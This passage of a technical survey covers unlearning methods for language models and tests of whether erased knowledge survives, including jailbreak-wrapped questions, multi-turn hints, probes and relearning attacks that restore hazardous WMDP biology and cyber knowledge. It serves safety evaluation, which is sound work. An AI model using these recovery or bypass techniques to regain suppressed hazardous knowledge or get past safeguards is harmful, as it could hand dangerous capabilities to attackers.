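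The selection mainly helps by reducing damage. Across all four methods, it raised MMLU by 0.6 to 4.8 points, while biology scores fell by at most 2.1 points and cybersecurity scores by 0.7 to 4.5 points. In seven of the eight cases, cybersecurity scores ended up below the 28% to 30% that a perfect edit should leave, so these edits probably removed some harmless knowledge too.

Wu and Zhou also offer a theory of why selection works. They split each token's gradient into a part that removes the knowledge and a part that only does harm, and show that dropping the uninformative tokens improves the ratio of the first to the second. If a fifth of the tokens carry all the useful signal, the ratio improves roughly fivefold. But the proof assumes that the other tokens contribute nothing to forgetting on average, which is in doubt when an ordinary phrase can be used in place of a name.

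Wu and Zhou's own trials give the assumption some support on TOFU, where selecting 20% of tokens worked better than selecting 10% or 60%. But TOFU answers are short sentences about a single fact, whereas in an expert's account of a procedure, the knowledge may lie in the order of events or in a comparison spread over a paragraph. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that their scores may be less precise when a text conveys facts through pronouns or implicit references, and that concentrating on so few tokens could leave traces of the knowledge behind. They did not test how easily further training would bring the knowledge back.

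### Losing the cue

Token weighting treats the words of the answer as the place to make the change. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked at the words of the question instead. Their tool, UNPACT, removes one prompt token at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \text{ without } x_i,\; y)$$

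LP is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer $y$. The keywords are the tokens with the largest positive contributions. Zhang and colleagues call this the model's focus, but it measures each token's effect on the answer and doesn't use the model's attention weights.

One question was about the pay rise that nurses and other health workers in Scotland accepted from April 2023. Before the edit, the model relied on tokens such as "What", "rise" and "Scotland", and answered 6.5%. Afterwards, these tokens had lost their influence and the model answered 7%, though it could still tell that the answer should be a percentage.

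Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with six unlearning methods and three models. The table shows how often an edited model kept roughly the same keywords as before, averaged over the methods:

| Text | When the answer was still right | When the answer was now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| WMDP biology | 24.3% | 18.0% |

They conclude that unlearning works mainly by breaking the link between keywords and the answer. The news results fit this well. But for RMU, the share fell only from 66.7% to 56.9% even on news, so losing the keywords can't fully explain how that method works.

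The WMDP results are weaker still. Keywords had changed in about three-quarters of the cases where models still answered correctly, so a change of keywords doesn't necessarily make a model lose the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format makes the keywords less important. The comparison itself also has a problem, because UNPACT finds the keywords behind whatever answer the model gives, and a wrong answer would probably rest on different words from a right one even if nothing else had changed.

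Still, the finding helps explain the sentence about the scar. If an edit mostly stops certain cues from retrieving a fact, another cue may still retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues found that redirecting an edited model's attention to the relevant words often restored the answer without changing the weights.

Their study also gives one reason why token weighting is appealing. When an edit went too far and the model wrote nonsense, none of the prompt tokens had much influence any more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to penalizing every word of the forget set equally, which weakens the model's use of common words like "get" and "did" as well as the names.

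### Probability that moves to a paraphrase

Knowledge is also spread across tokens in the output, because one fact has many wordings. Lowering the probability of one token raises the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind WMDP) argue that this also happens with whole answers, and call it the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever an edit takes from one answer has to go to others. The most likely alternatives tend to be paraphrases of the original answer.

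Suppose a model can answer a question about a writer's language in four ways:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She writes in English | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Her books are in English | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| English is the language she uses | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| She writes in French | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The edit removes nine-tenths of the first answer's probability, and the other answers share it in proportion to their original probabilities. The probability that the model says "English" in some form falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. Assuming proportional sharing is generous to the edit, since gradient ascent tends to give the likeliest alternatives more than a proportional share.

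A real case from TOFU is similar. Before unlearning, a small Llama model said that the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After negative preference optimisation, it said "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the answer's ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20. The unlearning looks successful by both measures, but the model still stated the fact it was supposed to lose. Gradient ascent failed in the opposite way, leaving the model to answer another question by repeating the word "always".

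To see whether such cases are typical, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and used a language model to grade their similarity in meaning to the original answers. The most probable fifth were closest. After negative preference optimisation, the edited model's answers were nearly as close, and much closer than those of a model that had never been trained on text about the authors. During training, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation both made the likely paraphrases more probable at first. This effect disappeared under gradient ascent as the whole model broke down, but it lasted under negative preference optimisation.

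Their remedy is to unlearn what the model would say instead. The token version mixes the correct token with the model's own top $k$ predictions, and pushes down the mixture. Let $p_v$ be the probability of an alternative token $v$ among those top $k$, let $P$ be their total probability, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the mixture that comes from them. Plain gradient ascent changes the score of $v$ in proportion to $p_v$. With the mixture, the change is proportional to

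$$p_v - \lambda\,\frac{p_v}{P} = p_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P}\right)$$

The paper's theorem reaches the same conclusion, although its definitions have a sign reversed. With $P = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the alternative gets 44% of the boost it would have had. The boost is smaller but still positive, unless $\lambda$ is larger than $P$. A second version, which works on whole sentences, samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set, so that training lowers the probability of paraphrases too. In the paper's charts, the probability of the likely alternatives falls steadily with both versions.

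On the standard TOFU measures, the sentence version beat negative preference optimisation by 0.01 to 0.07 on a combined score from 0 to 1. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, it scored 26% on biology and 27% on cybersecurity, and it scored 54% on MMLU. On the same three tests, negative preference optimisation scored 27%, 30% and only 44%, and RMU scored 29%, 27% and 55%. The remedy therefore repairs much of the damage done by methods that lower probabilities, and brings them about level with RMU.

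These WMDP scores don't measure paraphrasing, because a multiple-choice test records only the letter the model picks. The evidence for the squeezing effect comes from short answers about invented authors. Technical prose probably behaves the same way, since experts can usually word the same instruction in several ways, but this has not been tested. The effect is also a problem for token weighting, because concentrating the penalty on the word "English" does not stop a model from writing "the language of Shakespeare".

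### Features inside the network

If neither the question's wording nor the answer's identifies a concept, an editor can look for something inside the model that responds to the concept however it is worded. A single neuron rarely does this, because each one helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large set. These directions, called features, often match ideas people recognise.

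PISCES, the method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose, uses such features to edit the weights. An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors $v_i$, one per neuron, each multiplied by how active the neuron is. PISCES cleans these vectors:

1. Find the features that push the model toward words about the concept, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", and check the list by hand.
2. Break every MLP vector down into features.
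3. Select the vectors in which a listed feature is strong, meaning at least a fraction $\tau$ of the largest value it reaches in any vector.
4. In those vectors, replace the feature's value with a negative one, rebuild the vector and put it back in the model.

Suppose a vector contains the Harry Potter feature with a value of 4 and a feature for castles with a value of 2. If the Harry Potter feature never exceeds 5 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the vector qualifies, and the edit changes the 4 to, say, −5 and leaves the castle value at 2. The edit doesn't depend on which words the user typed, so it should work on the scar sentence as well as on the name, provided both activate the same neurons.

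Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts and asked open questions about each. The table gives the results as percentages of each model's original score:

| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
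| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are nearly tied in the first three columns but differ in the last. After further training on text about the concept, with the test answers filtered out, the RMU model recovered nearly all of its original accuracy, while the PISCES model recovered about two-thirds. This suggests that PISCES removes some of the knowledge that RMU only hides, although it still leaves a lot.

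The method depends on finding a clean feature for the concept. It did best on concepts that had one, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. It did worse on others, including uranium, which had no clean feature and is the closest of the 11 concepts to a hazardous subject. Across all 11, a better match between features and concept was associated with lower accuracy after the edit (a correlation of −0.72). Editing more features was associated with lower MMLU scores.

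PISCES also leaves recognition largely intact. It selects features that make the model say certain words, and Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, left it out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions. They included CRISP, which instead selects features that are much more active on text about the concept than on neutral text. It then trains the model to suppress those features on the concept text while preserving them on the neutral text. On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP cut accuracy from 67.1% to 4.8% on open questions and from 84.4% to 36.9% on multiple-choice questions. The model rarely answered open questions about the erased concepts correctly, but it still did better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

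### What the embeddings hold

PISCES and CRISP both work on the MLPs. Suslik and colleagues suspected that this leaves out the embeddings, which do belong to individual tokens. An embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. Suslik and colleagues' method, EMBER, removes the concept from these vectors.

It starts with 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and arranges the embeddings of all their tokens as the columns of a matrix $E$. It then approximates this matrix as a product:

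$$E \approx Z\,Y$$

The columns $z_i$ of $Z$ are directions that several tokens share, and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of direction $z_i$ token $t$ contains. For each direction, the method keeps only the largest 1% of these amounts and sets the others to zero, so a direction applies to a small group of related tokens. It keeps the directions that are much stronger in tokens found only in the concept's sentences than in those found only in neutral ones, and a language model checks the choice. The edit to each affected token is

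$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \text{concept}} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

With $\delta = 1$, this subtracts the concept's share of the embedding. Larger values subtract more and often worked better. The rest of the embedding does not change.

The edit touches very little. It changed between 22 and 174 tokens per concept on Llama, and between 31 and 86 on Gemma, which is at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Yet it had a large effect on multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts. In the table, "retrained" gives the accuracy after further training on text about the concept:

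| Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma, retrained | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – | 84.4% | – |
| EMBER alone | 49.4% | – | 45.8% | – |
| Random noise on the same tokens | 62.2% | – | 76.9% | – |
| RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 47% | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 42% | 26.9% | 52% |

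EMBER alone removed about two-thirds of Llama's advantage over guessing. Noise of a comparable size on the same tokens removed much less, so the direction of the change matters. The two Llama models edited with RMU scored the same after the edit, but the one with intact embeddings regained far more with further training. Suslik and colleagues also tested their own variant, which applies a similar factorisation to the MLPs and adds EMBER. On Llama, it reached only 35% after retraining.

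This is evidence against the idea that single tokens hold nothing, but an embedding can matter for two reasons. It may store facts about the concept, or it may only tell the later layers which concept the text is about, in which case the edit blocks access to the facts without removing them. The examples seem to fit the second explanation better. An edited Gemma model answered correctly about Prince Harry, but when Suslik and colleagues asked it who the main character in Harry Potter is, it asked for more context, as if it did not recognise the name. The retraining results fit either explanation, since a model may also relearn more slowly when it can't recognise the key words in the new training text.

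Results were less favourable on open-ended questions. Adding EMBER to CRISP raised accuracy on the erased concepts from 4.8% to 10.8% on Llama and from 2.1% to 10.1% on Gemma, though accuracy on similar subjects rose by much more. Suslik and colleagues had chosen the settings for multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain this.

Changing a token also affects its harmless uses. After an edit to remove the concept of Valentine's Day, a Llama model could still describe the scent of a rose. But when Suslik and colleagues asked it to define romance, it described a musical style, and when they asked for a romantic film to watch that evening, it got stuck in a loop. Such failures were most common for words closely tied to the concept. They also occurred with methods that don't change the embeddings, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

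EMBER edits a list of tokens, so it can miss a concept expressed in other words. Suslik and colleagues point out that erasing English tokens would not suppress the concept in another language. The edit should also miss descriptions that use ordinary words such as "scar", "boy" and "platform", because these are common enough to appear in neutral text and EMBER leaves such tokens alone. Virology would be harder to erase than Harry Potter because it shares so many of its terms with medicine.

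### Which location each result supports

Causal tracing supports the view that when a prompt names its subject, the model retrieves information about that subject at the last token of the name. Hase and colleagues' reply showed, however, that causal tracing is poor evidence about where to edit. EMBER suggests that the embeddings matter too, and that leaving them unchanged makes an erased concept easier to relearn.

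The token-weighting results show that penalizing selected words during training harms the rest of the model less than penalizing all of them. This can be true even if the other words carry some of the knowledge. UNPACT and the squeezing effect are the best evidence that the other words do carry some of it, or at least that a fact can be prompted in more than one way and stated in more than one way.

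PISCES makes the strongest case that a concept has a location inside the network, but that location is a set of directions spread over many neurons, and some concepts have no clean set. Neither PISCES nor EMBER has a published WMDP score in these experiments. All of these methods would be easier to evaluate if each test question were asked twice, once with the concept's name and once with a description in its place, and the two scores were reported separately.

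## Tests for knowledge that remains after erasure

A model can score close to chance on WMDP without having lost any knowledge. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing its weights, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point (*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*). A model edited with RMU, which does change weights, scored slightly higher on the cybersecurity questions and slightly lower on MMLU.

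Their method, GUARD-IT, acts on the model while it runs:

1. Sort the forget set into clusters by topic, using a small separate model that turns texts into vectors.
2. For each cluster, average the main model's hidden activations at one early layer, and do the same for the retain set.
3. When a user asks a question, compare it with the clusters. If it resembles none of them, let the model answer as usual.
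4. Otherwise, average the activations of the matching clusters and remove the part that lies along the retain set's average. After rescaling, this gives a steering vector $s$.
5. Subtract a fraction $\alpha$ of $s$ from the model's activation $h$, and stretch the result back to its original length:

$$h' = (h - \alpha s)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha s\rVert}$$

Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights. They designed the method for companies that keep their weights private, because anyone who has the weights can skip the last step and recover the original model.

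GUARD-IT's WMDP score of 26.5% is within two points of the 25% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that the knowledge was erased. The test records only which answer letter the model chooses, and a small change to the activations can change that choice without removing any knowledge from the model.

Other tests check whether a model with a low score still has the knowledge, and they differ in how much access the tester needs. Anyone who can send the model messages can reword a question or argue with the answer. Reading the activations, inspecting the weights or training the model further requires access to the model itself.

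### Asking again

The simplest test is to ask the same question in a different way. If the new wording doesn't hint at the answer, a correct response must come from knowledge still in the model. Ye and colleagues' edits, for example, were much more effective for some question formats than for others.

Wording matters to GUARD-IT because the question determines whether any steering happens. On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, the steering switched on for 86% of questions about the erased authors. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the questions in seven kinds of jailbreak template (texts written to get past a model's safeguards), the share fell to 74%, and the unsteered model answered the rest. Even so, the answers to the wrapped questions overlapped much less with the correct answers than they did with the steering off (0.37 compared with 0.63).

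A tester can make more than one attempt in a conversation. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked edited models each WMDP biology question twice. In one version, they told the model when its first answer was wrong and asked it to try again. In another, they also removed the letter it had chosen from the options. In a third, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether its first answer was right.

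The hints change what counts as chance. A model that guesses gets 25% right the first time. If it then guesses among three letters on the questions it got wrong, its final score is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.50$$

So 50% is the mark to beat when the wrong letter is gone. A request to reconsider gives no information, and chance stays at 25%. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | First answer | Wrong letter removed (chance 50) | Asked to reconsider (chance 25) |
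|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, unedited | 66.9 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 24.9 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, unedited | 62.8 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.9 | 71.6 | 28.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 24.7 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| RMU | 32.1 | 55.8 | 29.2 |

The most telling result is in the last column. When Pan and Wang asked the Llama model edited with gradient ascent to reconsider, it changed only 17.8% of its answers, yet its accuracy rose by 16.5 points. More than nine in ten of the changes must have been from a wrong answer to the right one. Guessing among the three remaining options after dropping a wrong answer would find the right one only a third of the time, so the model clearly still had the knowledge when it gave its first answers.

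One possible explanation is that gradient ascent left the model strongly biased toward one letter, which would keep its score near 25% regardless of how much knowledge it retained. When that letter is removed, the model's ranking of the other three can reflect the retained knowledge. This would also explain why both models have high scores in the middle column.

But these edits left the Llama model unable to answer multiple-choice questions properly on any subject. Its single-turn MMLU score fell from 57.4% to 24.8% after gradient ascent and to 27.7% after negative preference optimisation. These results therefore don't show what a more careful version of either method would leave behind.

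RMU was the only edit that kept MMLU near its original level (55.2%), and almost none of the erased knowledge could be recovered from the edited model. This may be because the model responded less to corrections, rather than because the erasure was deeper. When Pan and Wang told the unedited Llama model that it was wrong, it nearly always changed its answer, but the RMU model did so only 18% of the time. When they ran the gradient methods at higher learning rates, the knowledge became harder to recover, but the models also stopped responding to corrections.

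In a second experiment, Pan and Wang asked the model several other questions and corrected its mistakes before asking the test question. In a Llama model unlearned with one version of negative preference optimisation, this raised WMDP accuracy from 25.8% to 33.0% when the earlier questions were about biology, and to 33.4% when they were about sociology.

Sociology questions can't supply facts about viruses, so this looks like recovered knowledge. But the sociology conversation also raised the model's MMLU score from 28.4% to 36.9%, so the good examples seem to have restored the damaged model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The biology knowledge was there, but the edit had hidden it along with everything else.

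By contrast, the RMU model's MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation about WMDP biology. Ling and colleagues found the same fault when they put a single hazardous question before a harmless one.

A model that fails to answer every rewording of a question that a tester tries may still answer one that wasn't tried. Testers can try only a limited number of rewordings, and an attacker has more time to search for one that works.

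### Erasure that goes too far

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also use membership-inference tests to check whether erased text can be distinguished from text the model was never trained on. These tests score each text by how likely it is to have been in the training data. The usual summary is the chance that an erased text scores higher than one the model was never trained on. After a perfect edit, this chance should be 0.5.

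Turani and colleagues ran five such tests on TOFU. Before the steering, all five separated the two groups almost perfectly. With the steering on, the scores on four of them fell to about 0.25. The erased texts seemed less familiar than texts the model had never seen, so a tester who reverses the rule can pick them out correctly about 75% of the time. Revealing which texts someone tried to erase is a serious leak for private records. It matters less for hazardous knowledge, since the subject is no secret, but it is still a reason not to treat the lowest possible score as the best one.

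### Probes on hidden activations

A model may work out an answer and then fail to express it. Linear probes look for this by predicting the right option from a hidden activation $h$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(A h + b)$$

The tester trains the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ on some questions and measures accuracy on others. The two sets of questions must be separate because, if the activation has 4,096 entries, $A$ and $b$ together contain 16,388 numbers, enough to fit the answers to a few thousand questions even if the activations contain nothing relevant.

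A probe's high accuracy on new questions shows that the activations carry information about the right answer, but the model may not use that information, and the information may not come from knowledge of the subject. For example, if the right options tended to be longer than the wrong ones, the probe could learn to detect length. Running the same probe on a model that never learned the subject would expose this.

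Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. Probes on models edited with ELM and RMU scored close to chance, but a probe only measures the activations a model computes for a particular input, not what its weights would compute if the input's representation were intact. RMU makes the activations on all hazardous text nearly identical at an early layer, so no probe at that layer or later can distinguish one question from another, even if the later layers still store the facts. We would therefore expect near-chance accuracy from RMU whether or not the knowledge survives.

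### Looking for traces in the weights

Looking at the weights directly would be better, but few of them mean anything to a person on their own. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found some that do. Like PISCES, their test works with the fixed vectors that add up to an MLP layer's output. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, showing which ones the vector makes more likely. For one vector in their study, the high-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry".

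They built a benchmark, ConceptVectors, from vectors like this one:

1. Take all 352,256 MLP vectors in a model and discard the 30% in each layer that seem least likely to express a concept.
2. Have GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector express one concept, and check the best ones by hand.
3. Add random noise to a chosen vector and ask the model questions about its concept and about five others.
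4. Keep the vector only if the noise changes the answers about its own concept and leaves the others much as they were.

The final check removed 19% of the candidates in Llama 2 7B and 27% of those in OLMo 7B, an open model from a different developer. It left 285 vectors in all, each tied to one concept.

To test an edit, Hong and colleagues compare a vector's top tokens before and after. If $T$ is the old set and $T'$ the new one, the Jaccard similarity is

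$$J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

Two sets of 200 tokens that share 198 have a similarity of 198/202, or 0.98. The table gives results for Llama 2. The last two columns show how much the edited model's answers overlap with its answers before the edit, from 0 to 1:

| Edit | Similarity of top tokens | Answers about the erased concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
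| Negative preference optimisation | 0.985 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Noise on the vector itself | 0.058 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Gradient difference and negative preference optimisation greatly changed the model's output, but the vectors lost only one or two of their top 200 tokens. On OLMo, such training methods left similarities of 0.96 to 0.97. Hong and colleagues conclude that these edits stop the model from using the knowledge but don't remove it.

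RMU's similarity of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks. All the vectors for Llama come from layer 12 or above. If the edit changed only early layers, as Li and colleagues recommend, it could not have changed these vectors. Hong and colleagues also tried a stronger version of RMU, which lowered the similarity to 0.72.

The last row shows that a changed vector doesn't prove removal. The noise wiped out nearly all of the top tokens, yet the answers still had an overlap of 0.67 with the original ones. A single vector holds only part of a model's knowledge about a concept, so Hong and colleagues treat changing it as a minimum requirement for erasure. Even that requirement is debatable, because a vector would do no harm if an edit permanently cut it off from anything that activates it. However, further training might reconnect it.

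The method also depends on finding a clean vector for the concept. Hong and colleagues chose concepts that had one, looked only at MLP layers, and acknowledge that rarer knowledge may take a subtler form. Expert virology is much less likely than Harry Potter to have such a vector, so there may be few vectors to test for hazardous subjects.

### Relearning, and the objection to it

A relearning test briefly trains the edited model further and measures how fast it regains the erased knowledge. The test needs full access to the weights, which an attacker also has when the model is open-weight. A model that regains the knowledge within a few minutes is not safe to release.

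Relearning is an imperfect test of what the model still knows, however, because the training may teach the facts afresh. A student who has never opened a virology textbook will do well in the exam after reading the answers the night before. Likewise, if the training text contains the answers, a high score afterwards is little evidence of what was in the weights beforehand.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to tell whether retraining recovers erased facts or teaches them again. They erase a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of historical events, because learning when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated battle. If the model regains the dates it wasn't retrained on, they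 must have come from its own weights.

In models unlearned with the methods available at the time, including RMU and gradient difference, this training recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-option test. A model that began at 65%, for example, would return to about 57%, and its advantage over guessing would be about four-fifths of what it was.

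Training on some facts probably brings back others because the edit blocks them all in the same way. If RMU shifts every hazardous activation by roughly the same vector, the model has to undo that shift to answer even a few questions correctly, which makes the other facts accessible again. If an edit had removed each fact separately, training on some would not recover the rest.

Deeb and Roger also found that facts a model had learned in its original training came back more readily than facts researchers had taught it shortly before erasing them. TOFU and other benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make an edit seem more robust than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

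Their design gives a convincing answer only when knowledge returns. If it doesn't, training for longer or on a different set of facts might still bring it back. The design also works best for facts that don't depend on each other, but much of a technical field consists of interdependent facts.

### How hard the attacker trains

The result of a relearning test also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier methods at a range of learning rates. Nine were ways of editing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the tenth was filtering hazardous text out of a model's training data. The researchers counted the training steps each model needed to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions, stopping each run after at most 510 steps.

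Each cell in the last two columns gives the average number of steps and the accuracy at the end:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Lowest rate ($10^{-6}$) | Highest rate ($3 \times 10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.2% | 93 steps, 60.7% | 10 steps, 60.9% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps, 60.7% | 20 steps, 67.1% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps, 55.8% | 23 steps, 65.1% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 28.2% | 510 steps, 50.6% | 46 steps, 63.1% |
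| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 steps, 44.4% | 50 steps, 62.4% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps, 30.7% | 66 steps, 61.8% |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | – | 126 steps, 61.8% |

At the lowest rate, most of the edits appear to hold. TAR, a method designed to resist further training, gained less than two points in 510 steps at that rate, but at the highest rate it passed 60% after 66 steps. Testing it only at the lowest rate would have made it look successful. None of the ten methods kept the model below 60% at every rate.

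However, the unedited model also started below 60% and then passed it, so the training must have taught it something, whether new facts or just how to handle this kind of question. The model with filtered training data passed 60% too, although it presumably never learned much of the material. So reaching 60% doesn't prove that an edit left the knowledge in place.

Speed is better evidence. At the highest rate, the edited models needed between 20 and 66 steps, compared with 10 for the unedited model and 126 for the filtered one. The filtered model took longest even though it started well ahead of the edited ones. We would expect this if the edited models were recovering old knowledge and the filtered one was mostly learning something new. The comparison is loose because the filtered model isn't a version of Llama and may learn at a different pace.

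ELM had the lowest accuracy before the extra training, and its accuracy recovered fastest. RMU's recovered nearly as fast. Earlier probes had detected almost none of the erased knowledge in models edited with these two methods, though those were different models.

### What the best-looking edits gave back

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, combined relearning with a measure of where an edit had changed the model. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts is to that weight:

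$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts and $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$. If $F$ is the list of these numbers before the edit and $F'$ the list afterwards, the relative change is $\lVert F - F'\rVert / \lVert F\rVert$. A large change on hazardous text and a small one on Wikipedia suggest that the edit mainly affected how the model handles text on or near its target subject. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that the measure doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, so they added the relearning test.

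They edited Llama 3.1 8B with 12 methods and then trained 11 of the results on 50 documents from the forget set, five times over. These are four of them, with WMDP accuracy averaged over biology and cybersecurity:

| Edit | WMDP accuracy lost, relative to the original | Change on hazardous text | Change on Wikipedia | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 27.4 points |
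| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 4.2% | 15.3% | at most 1.2 points |
| Random Steering Vector | none | 0.03% | 0.2% | at most 0.6 points |

Among the edits that left the model working, RMU and Adaptive RMU had lowered the WMDP score most. Their scores also rose most after the training, and seem to have recovered fully. Gradient ascent cut accuracy by 55.1% in relative terms and ended at chance (25%), which implies that the model began at about 56%. On that estimate, RMU had removed about 27 points and Adaptive RMU about 30, almost exactly what the training restored.

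The 50 documents came from the forget set, so this test lacks Deeb and Roger's safeguard, and some of the documents may contain answers to test questions. But those answers could hardly account for the 27-point gain. The two parts of WMDP have 3,260 questions in total, so the gain means about 880 more right answers, and each document would have to supply about 18 of them. The training much more likely restored access to knowledge the model already had.

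Ataee and Triantafillou also found that models whose edits caused a larger change on hazardous text tended to regain more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models). This is partly because an edit that removed nothing, such as Random Steering Vector at the settings they used, leaves no lost accuracy to regain. Low recovery therefore means little unless the score had fallen first.

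Gradient ascent's result is more misleading because the method also damaged the model's handling of ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose roughly a thousandfold, and general accuracy dropped sharply. The score for the erased knowledge fell to chance and barely recovered, which makes this look like the most durable erasure in the table. The knowledge didn't come back because the model could no longer answer much of anything, and 50 documents were too few to repair it.

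Extra training might repair a model that unlearning has damaged, which would improve its answers on every subject, including the erased one. When Hu and colleagues trained damaged models on meaningless filler text, the models' answers to hazardous questions improved a little. A relearning test should therefore report general accuracy before and after the extra training. If MMLU scores rise along with WMDP scores, part of the apparent recovery may come from this general repair.

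## Making removal last against further training

A few dozen training steps at a high enough learning rate undid the edits that Rosati and colleagues tested. A developer can try to slow this reversal by training the finished model to resist further training, or by copying the edited model's behaviour into fresh weights. The developer can also keep the knowledge out during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

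### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tamper-resistant training in 2024, and their method, TAR, was one of those in Rosati's test. The developer plays the attacker during training. At each step they fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text, measure how much the copy has learned, and then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have taught it less. In outline, training minimises

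$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, and $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked model still does badly on the hazardous material.

The method takes a lot of compute because every update requires a simulated attack. It also may not protect against attacks unlike the simulated ones, as TAR's failure at higher learning rates suggests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left the method out of its comparison because it was compute-intensive and delicate, and noted that it had also made models less fluent in earlier tests.

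A cheaper approach replaces the simulated attack with the single worst small change to the weights. This is sharpness-aware minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\Big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the knowledge is suppressed. The aim is to find a flat region of the loss, where suppression survives any change $\delta$ of length up to $\rho$. Rosati and colleagues tried this with negative preference optimisation. At the highest learning rate, the average number of steps to pass 60% rose from 46 to 63, but the spread between runs without the defence was 25 steps, so the gain may be due to chance.

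### Making the attacker's training slow

Another family of defences, called immunization, tries to shape the loss on hazardous text so that gradient descent makes slow progress on it. A two-weight example shows how this could work. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2)$$

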